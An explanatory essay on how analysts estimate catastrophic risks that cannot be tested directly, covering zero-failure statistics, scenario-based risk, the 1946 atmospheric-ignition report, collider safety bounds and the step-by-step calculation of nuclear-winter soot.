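# Estimating catastrophic risk when a full-scale test is impossible

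## Why some catastrophes cannot be tested, and what replaces the test

A large nuclear war would set cities on fire. The smoke could rise high enough to dim the sun for years, and crops could then fail in countries that took no part in the war. Nobody can burn cities to measure how much food the world would lose. The same problem arises with a reactor meltdown beside a city, the escape of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory, and a disaster caused by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Governments and companies still have to decide how many weapons to keep, where to build reactors and which AI systems to release, so they rely on estimates that analysts make from indirect evidence.

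The smoke question shows how indirect that evidence can be. At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed it in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review follows a causal pathway: which weapons explode and where, what burns, how much smoke rises and how high, how long it stays there, what happens to sunlight, temperature and rain, how crops respond, and how people and markets react. Scientists understand the climate part of this pathway fairly well but know much less about how modern cities burn and how societies would behave. The National Academies concluded that the accumulated uncertainties prevent a precise estimate of any given war's effects.

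A full-scale test can be impossible for several reasons. Some tests, such as burning a city, would cause the harm being studied. Other events can happen only once. Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, physicists had to consider whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and they could not test this without putting the only atmosphere at risk. Law and ethics also rule out some experiments. Treaties restrict nuclear test explosions, and no ethics board would let researchers release a lethal virus to see how far it spreads. Rare events are hard to test for even when nothing forbids the test. Operators run full-size reactors every day, but decades without an accident prove little about the chance of a rare one.

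### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a device has completed *n* independent trials without a failure. If the probability of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the limit is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above roughly 3 percent.

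For a catastrophe, the tolerable rate is far lower. To show with 95 percent confidence that a yearly risk is below one in a million, *n* must reach about three million unit-years without a failure (a unit-year is one unit running for one year). A fleet of 400 reactors would need 7,500 years to reach that total, and the design would have to stay the same throughout. One accident during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million unit-years.

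Software engineers recognized early that some failures are too rare to measure by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so the expected wait for a failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that real requirements for fewer than one failure in a billion hours had prompted their work on the subject in 1990.

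Butler and Finelli also looked for ways to avoid the long wait. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and remove bugs. For one experimental program, their fitted trend implied that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years. Another is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. The calculated reliability is very high if the versions fail independently, but confirming their independence at such low failure rates would require the same impossible amount of testing.

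### Risk as a list of scenarios

When analysts cannot observe a whole event often enough to estimate its risk directly, they break it into pieces. The usual framework comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, a specific sequence of events that leads from an initial cause to a harm. Each scenario *s* has a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the set of all triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same three questions, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a short history of how the agency came to calculate risk.

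Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths and the certainty of one death have the same product, yet few people would regard them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much.

They also separated two ideas that share the word "probability". A frequency is the result of repeated trials, even if the trials are only imagined. They used "probability" to mean a degree of confidence, which can apply to an event that can happen only once. An analyst can therefore state how unsure they are about a frequency, for example by saying they are 90 percent confident that a given accident happens less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A full statement of risk then becomes a family of curves, one for each level of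 confidence.

### Chains of conditional probabilities

Most catastrophic scenarios need several things to go wrong in turn. If the harm requires events A, B, C and D, its probability is

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C),

where the upright bar means "given that". Take some invented figures for a laboratory. In a given year a worker catches the pathogen with probability 1/100. Given that, nobody notices in time with probability 1/10. The unnoticed worker infects someone outside with probability 1/5, and the health authorities then fail to contain the outbreak with probability 1/10. The product is one in 50,000 per year.

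If each of the four figures is wrong by a factor of two, the true risk could be sixteen times higher, about one in 3,100, if all are too low, or as low as one in 800,000 if all are too high. These extremes differ by a factor of 256, although no single figure is badly wrong. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the product is nearer a factor of four. But an analyst who is too optimistic about one link may well be too optimistic about the rest.

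Forgetting the "given that" can cause a larger error. Suppose exhaustion among the night staff explains both why the worker was infected and why nobody noticed. The probability of a missed infection might then be 1/2 instead of 1/10, which would raise the total fivefold. Engineers call it common-cause failure when supposedly independent safeguards fail for a shared reason.

### Bounds and best estimates

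The figure 3/*n* is a bound, a value that the risk cannot exceed if stated assumptions hold, though in this case only with 95 percent confidence. A best estimate is usually much lower. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.003. A Bayesian estimate combines the data with a prior, a statement of what was believed beforehand. A prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely gives a best estimate of about 0.001, and another standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.0005. These estimates differ by a factor of two, although both priors are supposed to add no information.

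*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound everywhere as a precaution can backfire once the number enters a further calculation, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises a similar objection about combined probabilities. If two links in a chain have each had no failures in *n* trials, multiplying their bounds gives 9/*n*². Under the equal-likelihood prior for both links, the chance that the true product exceeds this value is about 0.8 percent, well below the 5 percent that the analyst meant to allow. Because the figure is built from upper bounds, it is not comparable with a best estimate for another hazard.

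Caution can also become unworkable. In the late 1940s a US committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed that the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, should be 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor needed five miles. Bartel recounts that the committee gave its ignorance as the reason for such a wide margin. But the zones extended beyond even the remote Hanford weapons site, so the committee had to look for another approach. An upper bound on risk settles a decision if it falls below the level people will tolerate; otherwise they need a best estimate and an account of how wrong it could be.

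### What an estimate can get wrong

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into a model whose structure everyone accepts. Examples are how much combustible material stands on a hectare of a modern city and how much soot each ton of it gives off. An analyst can handle this doubt by running the model many times with different values and reporting the spread of the results.

Model uncertainty is doubt about a model's structure. The National Academies found that most current models of rising smoke plumes lack some of the moisture and cloud processes that could wash soot out before it reaches the stratosphere. Varying a model's inputs will not reveal the effect of a process it leaves out. The committee therefore recommended that several groups run their models on the same prescribed inputs, one stage of the pathway at a time, to show where the models differ. This comparison will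 not expose an error that all the models share.

Completeness is the degree to which an assessment includes every scenario that contributes to the risk. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford operation proposed to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster by studying each event in the chain separately and combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not produce realistic figures. Bartel attributes this partly to the staff's trouble imagining all the possible paths to failure. The National Academies' review was incomplete by design, because its terms of reference left out radioactive fallout.

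Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and giving it a probability like the rest. This was their reply to critics who said that no list is ever complete. They argued that there is always some evidence about this category, because no scenario in it has yet occurred. They also pointed out that any alternative to a reactor has unlisted scenarios too.

The proposal is helpful, but weaker than it looks. By the rule of three, 10,000 reactor-years without an unlisted accident show only that such accidents happen less than about three times in 10,000 reactor-years, which is a loose limit for a catastrophe. The count is also zero partly because analysts add each unforeseen accident to the list after it happens, which empties the "other" category again. How often analysts have had to add to the list would be a better guide to what is still missing.

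### Checking a program and validating a model

A computer model can fail because the program solves its equations wrongly, or because the equations do not describe the world. Programmers can look for the first kind of error by running the program on problems that have an exact solution and comparing the results. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that such checks can give high confidence, and that the major bottleneck is validation, which means comparing a model's output with observations of what it models.

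Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that agreement with observation cannot prove a model of a natural system correct. At the time, US agencies wanted "validated" models of how water might carry radioactive waste out of a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The argument starts from the fact that natural systems are open. A groundwater model needs the properties of the rock everywhere, but geologists measure them on small samples and must assume how they carry over to blocks metres or kilometres across. If the model disagrees with observation, the fault may lie in the theory or in any of these assumptions. If it agrees, it may still be wrong, because a different model might have fitted equally well and two errors might have cancelled. Reasoning that a correct model would match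 the data, that this one matches, and that it is therefore correct is a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent.

Oreskes and her co-authors accept that observations can confirm a model to a degree, and more strongly when they are numerous and varied. They also cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models after the predicted period had passed. None of the models had predicted accurately, and some had been fitted to short records that missed the range of natural conditions. Five cases from one field are a small sample, but they show that a model can fit past data well and still forecast poorly.

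Rykiel (1996) found that writers on ecological models contradicted one another, some treating validation as essential and others as impossible. They disagreed partly about what the word means. If validation means proving that a model is true, Oreskes and her co-authors are right that it is impossible, but that is also the case for weather forecasts. People trust forecasts because forecasters see the actual weather the next day and correct their methods. Analysts have no actual nuclear war to compare with their model, so they can check only parts of it, against events that resemble parts of the catastrophe.

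### How estimates change

When a full-scale test is impossible, analysts can revise an estimate in one of three ways. They can update the inputs, for example by replacing an older guess about the soot from burning building materials with a measurement. They can change the structure of the model. Older calculations of damage to the ozone layer treated smoke as soot alone, while newer ones include its organic compounds. Or they can change the list of scenarios. Many older studies of nuclear war assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, while the National Academies' committee proposed exchanges of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and a single detonation.

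The range printed beside an estimate usually comes from varying the model's inputs, so a new measurement tends to move the estimate within that range. Changing the model's structure or adding a scenario can move the estimate well outside the range, because the range doesn't account for those changes.

The evidence behind such estimates takes several forms, and analysts often combine them.

| Kind of evidence | How it stands in for the trial | Case |
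|---|---|---|
| Physical bound | Known laws limit what a process can do | Ignition of the atmosphere by a nuclear explosion; dangers from particle colliders |
| Analogue | A similar natural or accidental event checks part of a model | Smoke from very large wildfires |
| Chained simulation | The output of one model becomes the input of the next | Harvest losses after a nuclear war |
| Event tree and fault tree | An event tree follows one initiating event forward through the success or failure of each safeguard; a fault tree works back from a failure to its possible causes | Melting of a reactor core |
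| Accident record | Analysts compare the number of past accidents with a calculated rate | Core-melting accidents at power reactors |
| Expert elicitation | Specialists give probabilities through a structured procedure | Laboratory leaks, attacks and nuclear war |
| Tests of parts | Engineers test components or single abilities instead of the whole | Nuclear warheads; AI models |

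## How physics set limits on atmospheric ignition and collider risk

In the 1940s, physicists used known physical laws to argue that a nuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. From 1999, physicists made similar arguments that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth.

The worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere dates from 1942, when a small group met in Berkeley to plan the weapon. Edward Teller pointed out that air is mostly nitrogen and that two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. Nuclei repel each other electrically, so in a gas they fuse only at very high temperatures, when they collide very fast. If the bomb made the air hot enough for fusion, and the fusion heated the next layer of air, the burning might spread around the world. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that J. Robert Oppenheimer travelled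 by train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago. Hans Bethe, later head of theory at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, judged a chain reaction very unlikely.

### Energy gained and energy lost

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). A region of hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, and the burning can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. The three men calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. Wherever this ratio is above one, the region cools and the reaction dies out.

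They took the most dangerous reaction to be the fusion of two nitrogen-14 nuclei into magnesium-24 and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The electronvolt is the usual unit of energy in nuclear physics. The power produced per nitrogen nucleus is then

½ × *N* × ⟨σ*v*⟩ × 17.7 MeV,

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit of volume, *v* is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and σ is the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The brackets mean an average over all the speeds in the gas, and the half is there because each reaction uses two nuclei.

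Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so the three men deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every collision in which the nuclei touch causes a reaction, which makes σ about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. In a second calculation, they lowered σ for slow collisions, using George Gamow's formula for how often nuclei get through their electrical repulsion. They assumed that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV and that its products deposit all their energy where the reaction occurs. They also considered hydrogen, because an explosion over the sea could fill the air with steam, and found that its reactions with nitrogen could not add much to the total they had already assumed.

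The losses come mainly from electrons, which give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. Fusion products pass their energy to other nuclei faster than to electrons, so the electrons stay cooler than the nuclei and radiate less. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also allowed for this difference.

They found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. At low temperatures the margin is enormous, because hardly any nuclei overcome their repulsion. The margin shrinks as the air gets hotter. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes the report's lowest safety factor as about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV (about 116 billion degrees). A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

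A factor of 1.6 would be a thin margin on its own, because air at that temperature could have gone on burning if the true gains had been 60 percent higher than assumed. But a bomb would first have to heat enough air. The hot region must be wide enough to stop the fusion products before they escape. The report's example is a sphere with a radius of 57 metres, which holds about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus carries 15 MeV on average, so heating the nuclei alone takes about 10²⁰ joules, equivalent to some 23,000 megatons of TNT. That is more than a million times the yield of the first bomb and about 460 times that of the largest ever exploded, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton test of 1961.

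The assumption that radiation simply escapes is open to challenge. Wiescher and Langanke note that the fireball of the first test was opaque in its first milliseconds and held its heat in. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued that if the radiation stays inside, the reaction must also fill the whole heated space with radiation at the same temperature, and fusion produces far too little energy to do so. In a large burning region, X-rays on their way out would also collide with hot electrons (Compton scattering) and carry off still more energy.

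At the end of the report, the three physicists thought it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction could spread, but they called for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". They also warned that even if the reaction could not spread without limit, one that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide harm through its shock and radioactive contamination.

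### The date of the report and the "three in a million"

LA-602, the detailed argument that later readers can check, dates from 1946, the year after the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. Physicists had already done the calculation before the test, however. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces a 1991 interview in which Bethe said he had looked at the problem in 1942 and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He said the matter was "absolutely clear" before Trinity, and he credited Konopinski with much better calculations than his own. A 1947 history of the project, cited in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, also describes ignition as a danger that the calculations had excluded.

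A probability entered the story in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to Nautilus, Compton would let the project go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the scientists' estimate met that condition. Horgan reports the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and wrote that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

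LA-602 does not support either number. A safety factor compares two rates of energy flow. Turning it into a probability would have required estimating how likely it was that the cross section, the radiation losses or the list of reactions was wrong by a given amount, and LA-602 does not attempt this. If Compton did give a figure, it may have expressed his confidence in his colleagues' work. Bethe's "impossible" describes the outcome if the physics is right. He had earlier been more patient with the question. Bethe (1946), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described public concern about chain reactions in air and water as "very well taken" and in need of detailed examination.

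### What later measurements and calculations added

The US Atomic Energy Commission had reason to want better data, because the hydrogen bombs then being developed would release hundreds of times more energy than the first fission bombs. It paid for a new accelerator, which began operating at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee in 1952. Alexander Zucker and his colleagues used it to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Zucker later recalled that, for security reasons, nobody told them directly why the measurements mattered.

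In his own historical paper, Wiescher writes that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimate of the fusion rate, but he and Langanke write that the measured probability was below the cross section Teller had assumed. The second account is more informative and fits Wiescher's remark that Teller's crude figure was probably a reliable upper limit. On either account, the measurements replaced a deliberately pessimistic guess with data and did not suggest that the 1946 report had understated the danger.

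Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood returned to the theory in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979). They worked out what a nuclear detonation wave would need to travel an unlimited distance through a flat layer of gas or liquid. They considered one case in which the radiation is about as hot as the matter, which covers the opaque fireball, and another in which the matter is much hotter, which is close to the situation in LA-602. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation under any circumstances, a stronger claim than the one made in 1946.

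The weapons tests are limited evidence because they show that explosions of up to 50 megatons did not ignite the air, but not how close they came to doing so. Wiescher says in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024) that the limits "were luckily never tested". He thinks the atmosphere is too thin to burn, and points out that explosions in water, which is far denser, did not ignite the oceans either.

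### Castle Bravo and the missing reaction

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced about 15. Fallout reached inhabited atolls to the east and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the danger zone the US had announced.

The fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Roughly 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers treated the other 60 percent, lithium-7, as almost inert. They expected it at most to absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which decays far too slowly to affect an explosion. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and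 another neutron, so the lithium-7 could supply extra tritium, and the released neutron could cause further reactions. The additional fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

The omission had such a large effect because the predicted yield was a best estimate for a device built to burn. Any fuel the designers had overlooked added directly to the yield, and they had included no deliberately pessimistic assumption that might have allowed for it.

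Bravo's yield was about 2.5 times the prediction. An error of that size in LA-602's fusion gains would have eliminated the 1.6 margin at 10 MeV, and the claim that air could not burn at any temperature would have failed. The practical conclusion would probably have survived, because no bomb could heat the necessary volume of air to anything near 10 MeV. At the temperatures bombs do reach, electrical repulsion keeps almost all nuclei apart, and a few extra fusion reactions would have made little difference.

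The dangerous omission would have been a reaction that needed no high temperature. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them, which is also why they could break up lithium-7. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used measured neutron data to check whether the products of nitrogen fusion could add much energy, but according to Wiescher and Langanke they did not consider how the bomb's own neutrons would affect the air. Those neutrons turned nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled its concentration in the atmosphere.

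That reaction releases only about 0.6 MeV and uses up the neutron, so it cannot sustain a chain. Knocking an extra neutron out of nitrogen takes more than 10 MeV, which very few fission neutrons have. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, also constantly produce neutrons in the air without igniting it. The missing reaction therefore posed no ignition risk, but the pessimistic assumptions in LA-602 were not the reason, because they exaggerated only the reactions the report listed and gave no protection against one it omitted.

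### Cosmic rays as natural collider experiments

Particle colliders raised a similar question in 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began colliding gold nuclei in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Critics feared that a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, destroying everything as the change spread. They also feared that it might create a small black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, and if it were also more stable than ordinary matter, it could absorb them and grow.

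The usual reply is that cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some of them with more energy than any accelerator can supply. If such collisions made something that destroys planets, the planets would be gone. Observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, which weakens any argument that uses the Earth alone. Hut and Rees applied this reasoning to the stability of empty space in *How stable is our vacuum?* (1983). It works well there because a change in the vacuum, once begun, would spread at nearly the speed of light, however the particles that started it were moving.

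The risk from strangelets and black holes depends heavily on how fast they are moving when they are produced. A collider fires two beams at each other, so their momentum largely cancels and some products may be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, the products keep moving in the direction of the incoming particle.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, shows the size of the difference. Its designers planned for collisions between protons with a total energy of 14 trillion electronvolts. When a proton of energy *E* strikes a stationary proton of mass *m*, the energy *W* available for making new particles follows from

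*W*² ≈ 2*Emc*²,

where *c* is the speed of light. To match the LHC, the cosmic ray needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. Such rays do arrive, but anything that shares the overall motion of the collision then has about 7,500 times its rest energy. A black hole without electric charge would pass straight through the Earth at almost the speed of light. A few of those made in a collider, by contrast, might move slower than 11.2 kilometres per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity, and stay.

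### The strangelet bounds and Kent's objection

Brookhaven's director asked a panel of physicists to review the dangers. In *Review of speculative "disaster scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) used the Moon as a natural experiment. The Moon has no atmosphere, so heavy cosmic-ray nuclei hit the heavy nuclei in its surface directly. But a resulting strangelet might break apart as the lunar rock slowed it. The panel therefore had to assume how often collisions would produce strangelets that were already slow relative to the Moon. If all the strangelets shared the fast motion of the collision, the Moon's survival would provide little evidence about a collider's safety.

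Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Some of these collisions are nearly head-on and leave slow products, as in a collider. Stars would eventually sweep up any strangelets produced, and a strangelet that consumed a star would cause an outburst resembling a supernova. Dar and his colleagues used the observed number of supernovae to derive an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the probability that the collider would cause a catastrophe. The bound holds only if a strangelet lasts long enough to drift into a star, so it does not cover one that lives just long enough to reach the wall of a collider.

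Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, questioned whether such bounds were small enough. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he multiplied them by the world's population, then about six billion. A probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows for an expected 120 deaths, and few people would approve a physics experiment that they expected to kill that many bystanders. The most cautious of the Brookhaven panel's bounds allowed for 60,000 expected deaths.

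Kent then compared the bounds with the rules that protect the public from radiation. He found that meeting those rules would require a risk of catastrophe no higher than about one in ten billion per year, even if we were very tolerant of risk and placed no value on future generations. Counting future people would justify a limit many orders of magnitude lower.

These death tolls are upper limits, and Kent did not claim that 120 people were likely to die. The panel relied mainly on theory. Its members argued that strangelets, if they exist, probably carry a positive charge and so repel nuclei, and that a cold, fragile lump of matter is unlikely to form in such a violent collision. Kent acknowledged that the panel found these arguments decisive. He objected to the claim, which Dar and his co-authors had made and the panel had at first shared, that the astronomical bounds were reassuring enough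 on their own. He seems to be right about that, because neither group had worked out how much risk people would accept.

### Black holes that do not evaporate

By the time the LHC neared completion, attention had moved to black holes. In some theories, space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. If so, the LHC might have enough energy to create microscopic black holes. Stephen Hawking had predicted that black holes radiate energy, so ones this small should vanish almost instantly. A CERN study group relied on this prediction when it dismissed the danger in 2003. But nobody has observed a black hole evaporate this way, and Helfer's *Do black holes radiate?*, also from 2003, examined weaknesses in the prediction's theoretical derivation.

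Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dropped the assumption that black holes evaporate. They supposed that the LHC makes stable black holes and that the Earth captures some, which begin to take in matter. They then calculated how fast the black holes would grow under different assumptions about the extra dimensions. In some cases, growth is so slow that the Sun would reach the end of its life before the Earth suffered any noticeable effect. For the other cases, in which the Earth would be in danger sooner, they needed an argument based on observation.

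If the black holes kept an electric charge, matter would slow them easily. The Earth would have stopped those made by cosmic rays, and its long survival would be evidence of safety. Neutral ones made by cosmic rays, however, would pass through the Earth and leave no trace. Giddings and Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. Matter this dense can stop even a fast, neutral black hole. In the cases that threaten the Earth, a captured black hole would also destroy the white dwarf, in much less time than observed white dwarfs have existed. The survival of those stars therefore rules out black holes with the dangerous properties.

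The argument depends on how many sufficiently energetic cosmic rays have hit these stars, which in turn depends on what the rays consist of. In an iron nucleus, 56 protons and neutrons share the energy, so iron needs about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts to match a single proton at 10¹⁷ electronvolts, and cosmic rays become much rarer as energy rises. Strong magnetic fields can also reduce the rays' energy before they reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano therefore allowed for heavier nuclei and chose white dwarfs with weak fields.

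Neutron stars, which are far denser still, provided a further check. Their magnetic fields are usually too strong for the argument to apply directly, but many neutron stars orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays that hit this companion could create neutral black holes, and some of these would reach the neutron star because its magnetic field could not deflect them.

The bounds from the two kinds of star are not fully independent, because both rely on the same measurements of cosmic rays and on much of the same theory of how black holes slow down and grow. Within that theory, the result is stronger than the strangelet bounds because Giddings and Mangano's conclusion held even without the most doubtful premise. They did not assign a probability to their conclusion. Any remaining risk would come from a mistake in the argument or from a danger they did not consider. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg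 later used the collider case to ask how large the risk from a mistaken argument might be.

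## How a nuclear winter is calculated, step by step

Smoke from burning cities would certainly block some sunlight, so analysts need a best estimate of how much. They cannot argue that the effect is impossible, as physicists did for atmospheric ignition and collider disasters. They make the estimate with a simulation in which each step uses the result of the one before. The first steps estimate the source term, which here is the mass of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere, and the later steps calculate its effects. Soot is the black carbon in smoke, measured in teragrams (Tg), each equal to one million metric tons.

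### The first calculation, in 1983

In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that dust from a nuclear war would have little effect on the climate, because dust from large volcanic eruptions had had little effect. Smoke received attention only in 1982, when the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much of it burning forests would give off. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, soon known by their initials as TTAPS, were then reassessing the 1975 findings and added smoke to their work. *Nuclear winter*, the paper they published in 1983, used models first developed for volcanic eruptions.

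Their baseline war had more than 10,000 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons. According to *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, a review from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, TTAPS assumed that some 230,000 square kilometres of urban land would burn completely, an area equal to about 2,000 cities the size of San Francisco. Half a million square kilometres of forest would also burn, and together the fires would put more than 200 Tg of smoke into the air.

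The one-dimensional climate model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, in which sunlight, heat radiation and rising warm air set the temperature at each height. It had no winds to carry smoke from place to place, no seasons and no difference between day and night. TTAPS assumed that the smoke covered the Northern Hemisphere immediately. In many of the simulated wars, light at the ground fell to a few percent of normal. In the baseline war, major land areas cooled by about 35°C and stayed below freezing for more than a month.

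That figure applies to the middle of a continent. *Climate and Smoke*, the 1990 follow-up by Turco, Toon and colleagues, puts the cooling originally projected at 10 to 25°C for land on average and 30 to 35°C for continental interiors. TTAPS had calculated land and ocean separately, which left out the sea-warmed air that would moderate the cold on land.

The amount of smoke also depended on what TTAPS assumed about the targets. It assumed that forest cover around military sites matched the continental average, and forests supplied about 80 Tg of the total smoke. Most US missile fields lie in farmland or prairie. According to the Livermore review, a later, more detailed analysis of the targets by Small and Bush put the smoke from wild land at 2.2 Tg at most, though other scientists thought this somewhat low.

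### From explosions to soot

*Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (Toon, Turco and colleagues, 2007) sets out the source term for a much smaller war. Two countries each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons, each with about the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's most crowded urban areas. Fifty weapons was roughly the size of the smallest known arsenals at the time. Toon and his colleagues did not estimate how likely such a war was, so every later figure assumes that it happens.

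The soot from an attack on one country is then a product of six factors:

soot = weapons × area burned per weapon × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel burned × soot per kilogram burned × share that survives rain.

For an attack on Pakistan, the values are as follows.

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 50 | Assumption |
| Area burned by each | 13 km² | Analogue: the area that burned at Hiroshima |
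| Fuel per square metre | 280 kg | Calculation from population density and an average amount of fuel per person |
| Share of fuel burned | 1 | Assumption |
| Soot per kilogram burned | 0.02 kg | Typical values for wood, oil products, plastics and asphalt, weighted by the 1980 mix of materials |
| Share surviving rain | 0.8 | Assumption, with some support from forest fires |

The 50 fires cover 650 square kilometres, which hold 182 Tg of fuel. Burning it gives off about 3.6 Tg of soot, and rain removes some of this, leaving 2.9 Tg in the air. The same method gives 3.7 Tg for an attack on India, where the target areas are more crowded. A war between the two countries would therefore leave about 6.6 Tg in the air. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) reports the same total.

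The fuel value is the least direct of the six, because nobody has surveyed how much combustible material the dense centres of modern cities contain. An earlier study estimated the stock of flammable materials in the developed world around 1980 from yearly production and how long each material stays in use. Dividing that stock by the population gave about 11 metric tons per person, with a likely range of roughly 7 to 15. Another group's surveys of US cities imply between 8.7 and 17 tons per person, so two separate methods broadly agree for rich countries. Toon and colleagues multiplied the 11 tons by the number of people living in each target area.

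The population method assumes that a resident of Karachi has as much burnable material nearby as the average resident of the developed world had in 1980. Toon and his colleagues compared vehicle ownership, household waste and carbon emissions, and estimated that the true figure in developing countries might be a third to a half as large. They did not apply this correction, which would reduce the 6.6 Tg to between 2.2 and 3.3 Tg. However, Indian office buildings hold about as much fuel per floor as British ones, and one study of hypothetical American city centres found up to five times as much fuel per square metre as the population method gives.

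The last three factors have their own problems. Laboratory tests of smoke production cover only some fuels, and the conditions inside a burning city are unknown. Toon and his colleagues describe the values for the share of fuel that burns and the share of smoke that survives rain as upper limits. Collapsed buildings might bury much of their contents, and the Livermore review left open whether the most heavily blasted districts would burn at all. Dense forest-fire smoke can hinder rain by dividing a cloud's water among too many droplets, and smoke from Canadian fires has reached the stratosphere with little sign of loss. It is uncertain whether smoke from a burning city would behave the same way.

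If fuel per person is half the assumed value, half of that fuel burns, and half the soot remains after rain, the estimate falls from 6.6 Tg of soot to about 1 Tg.

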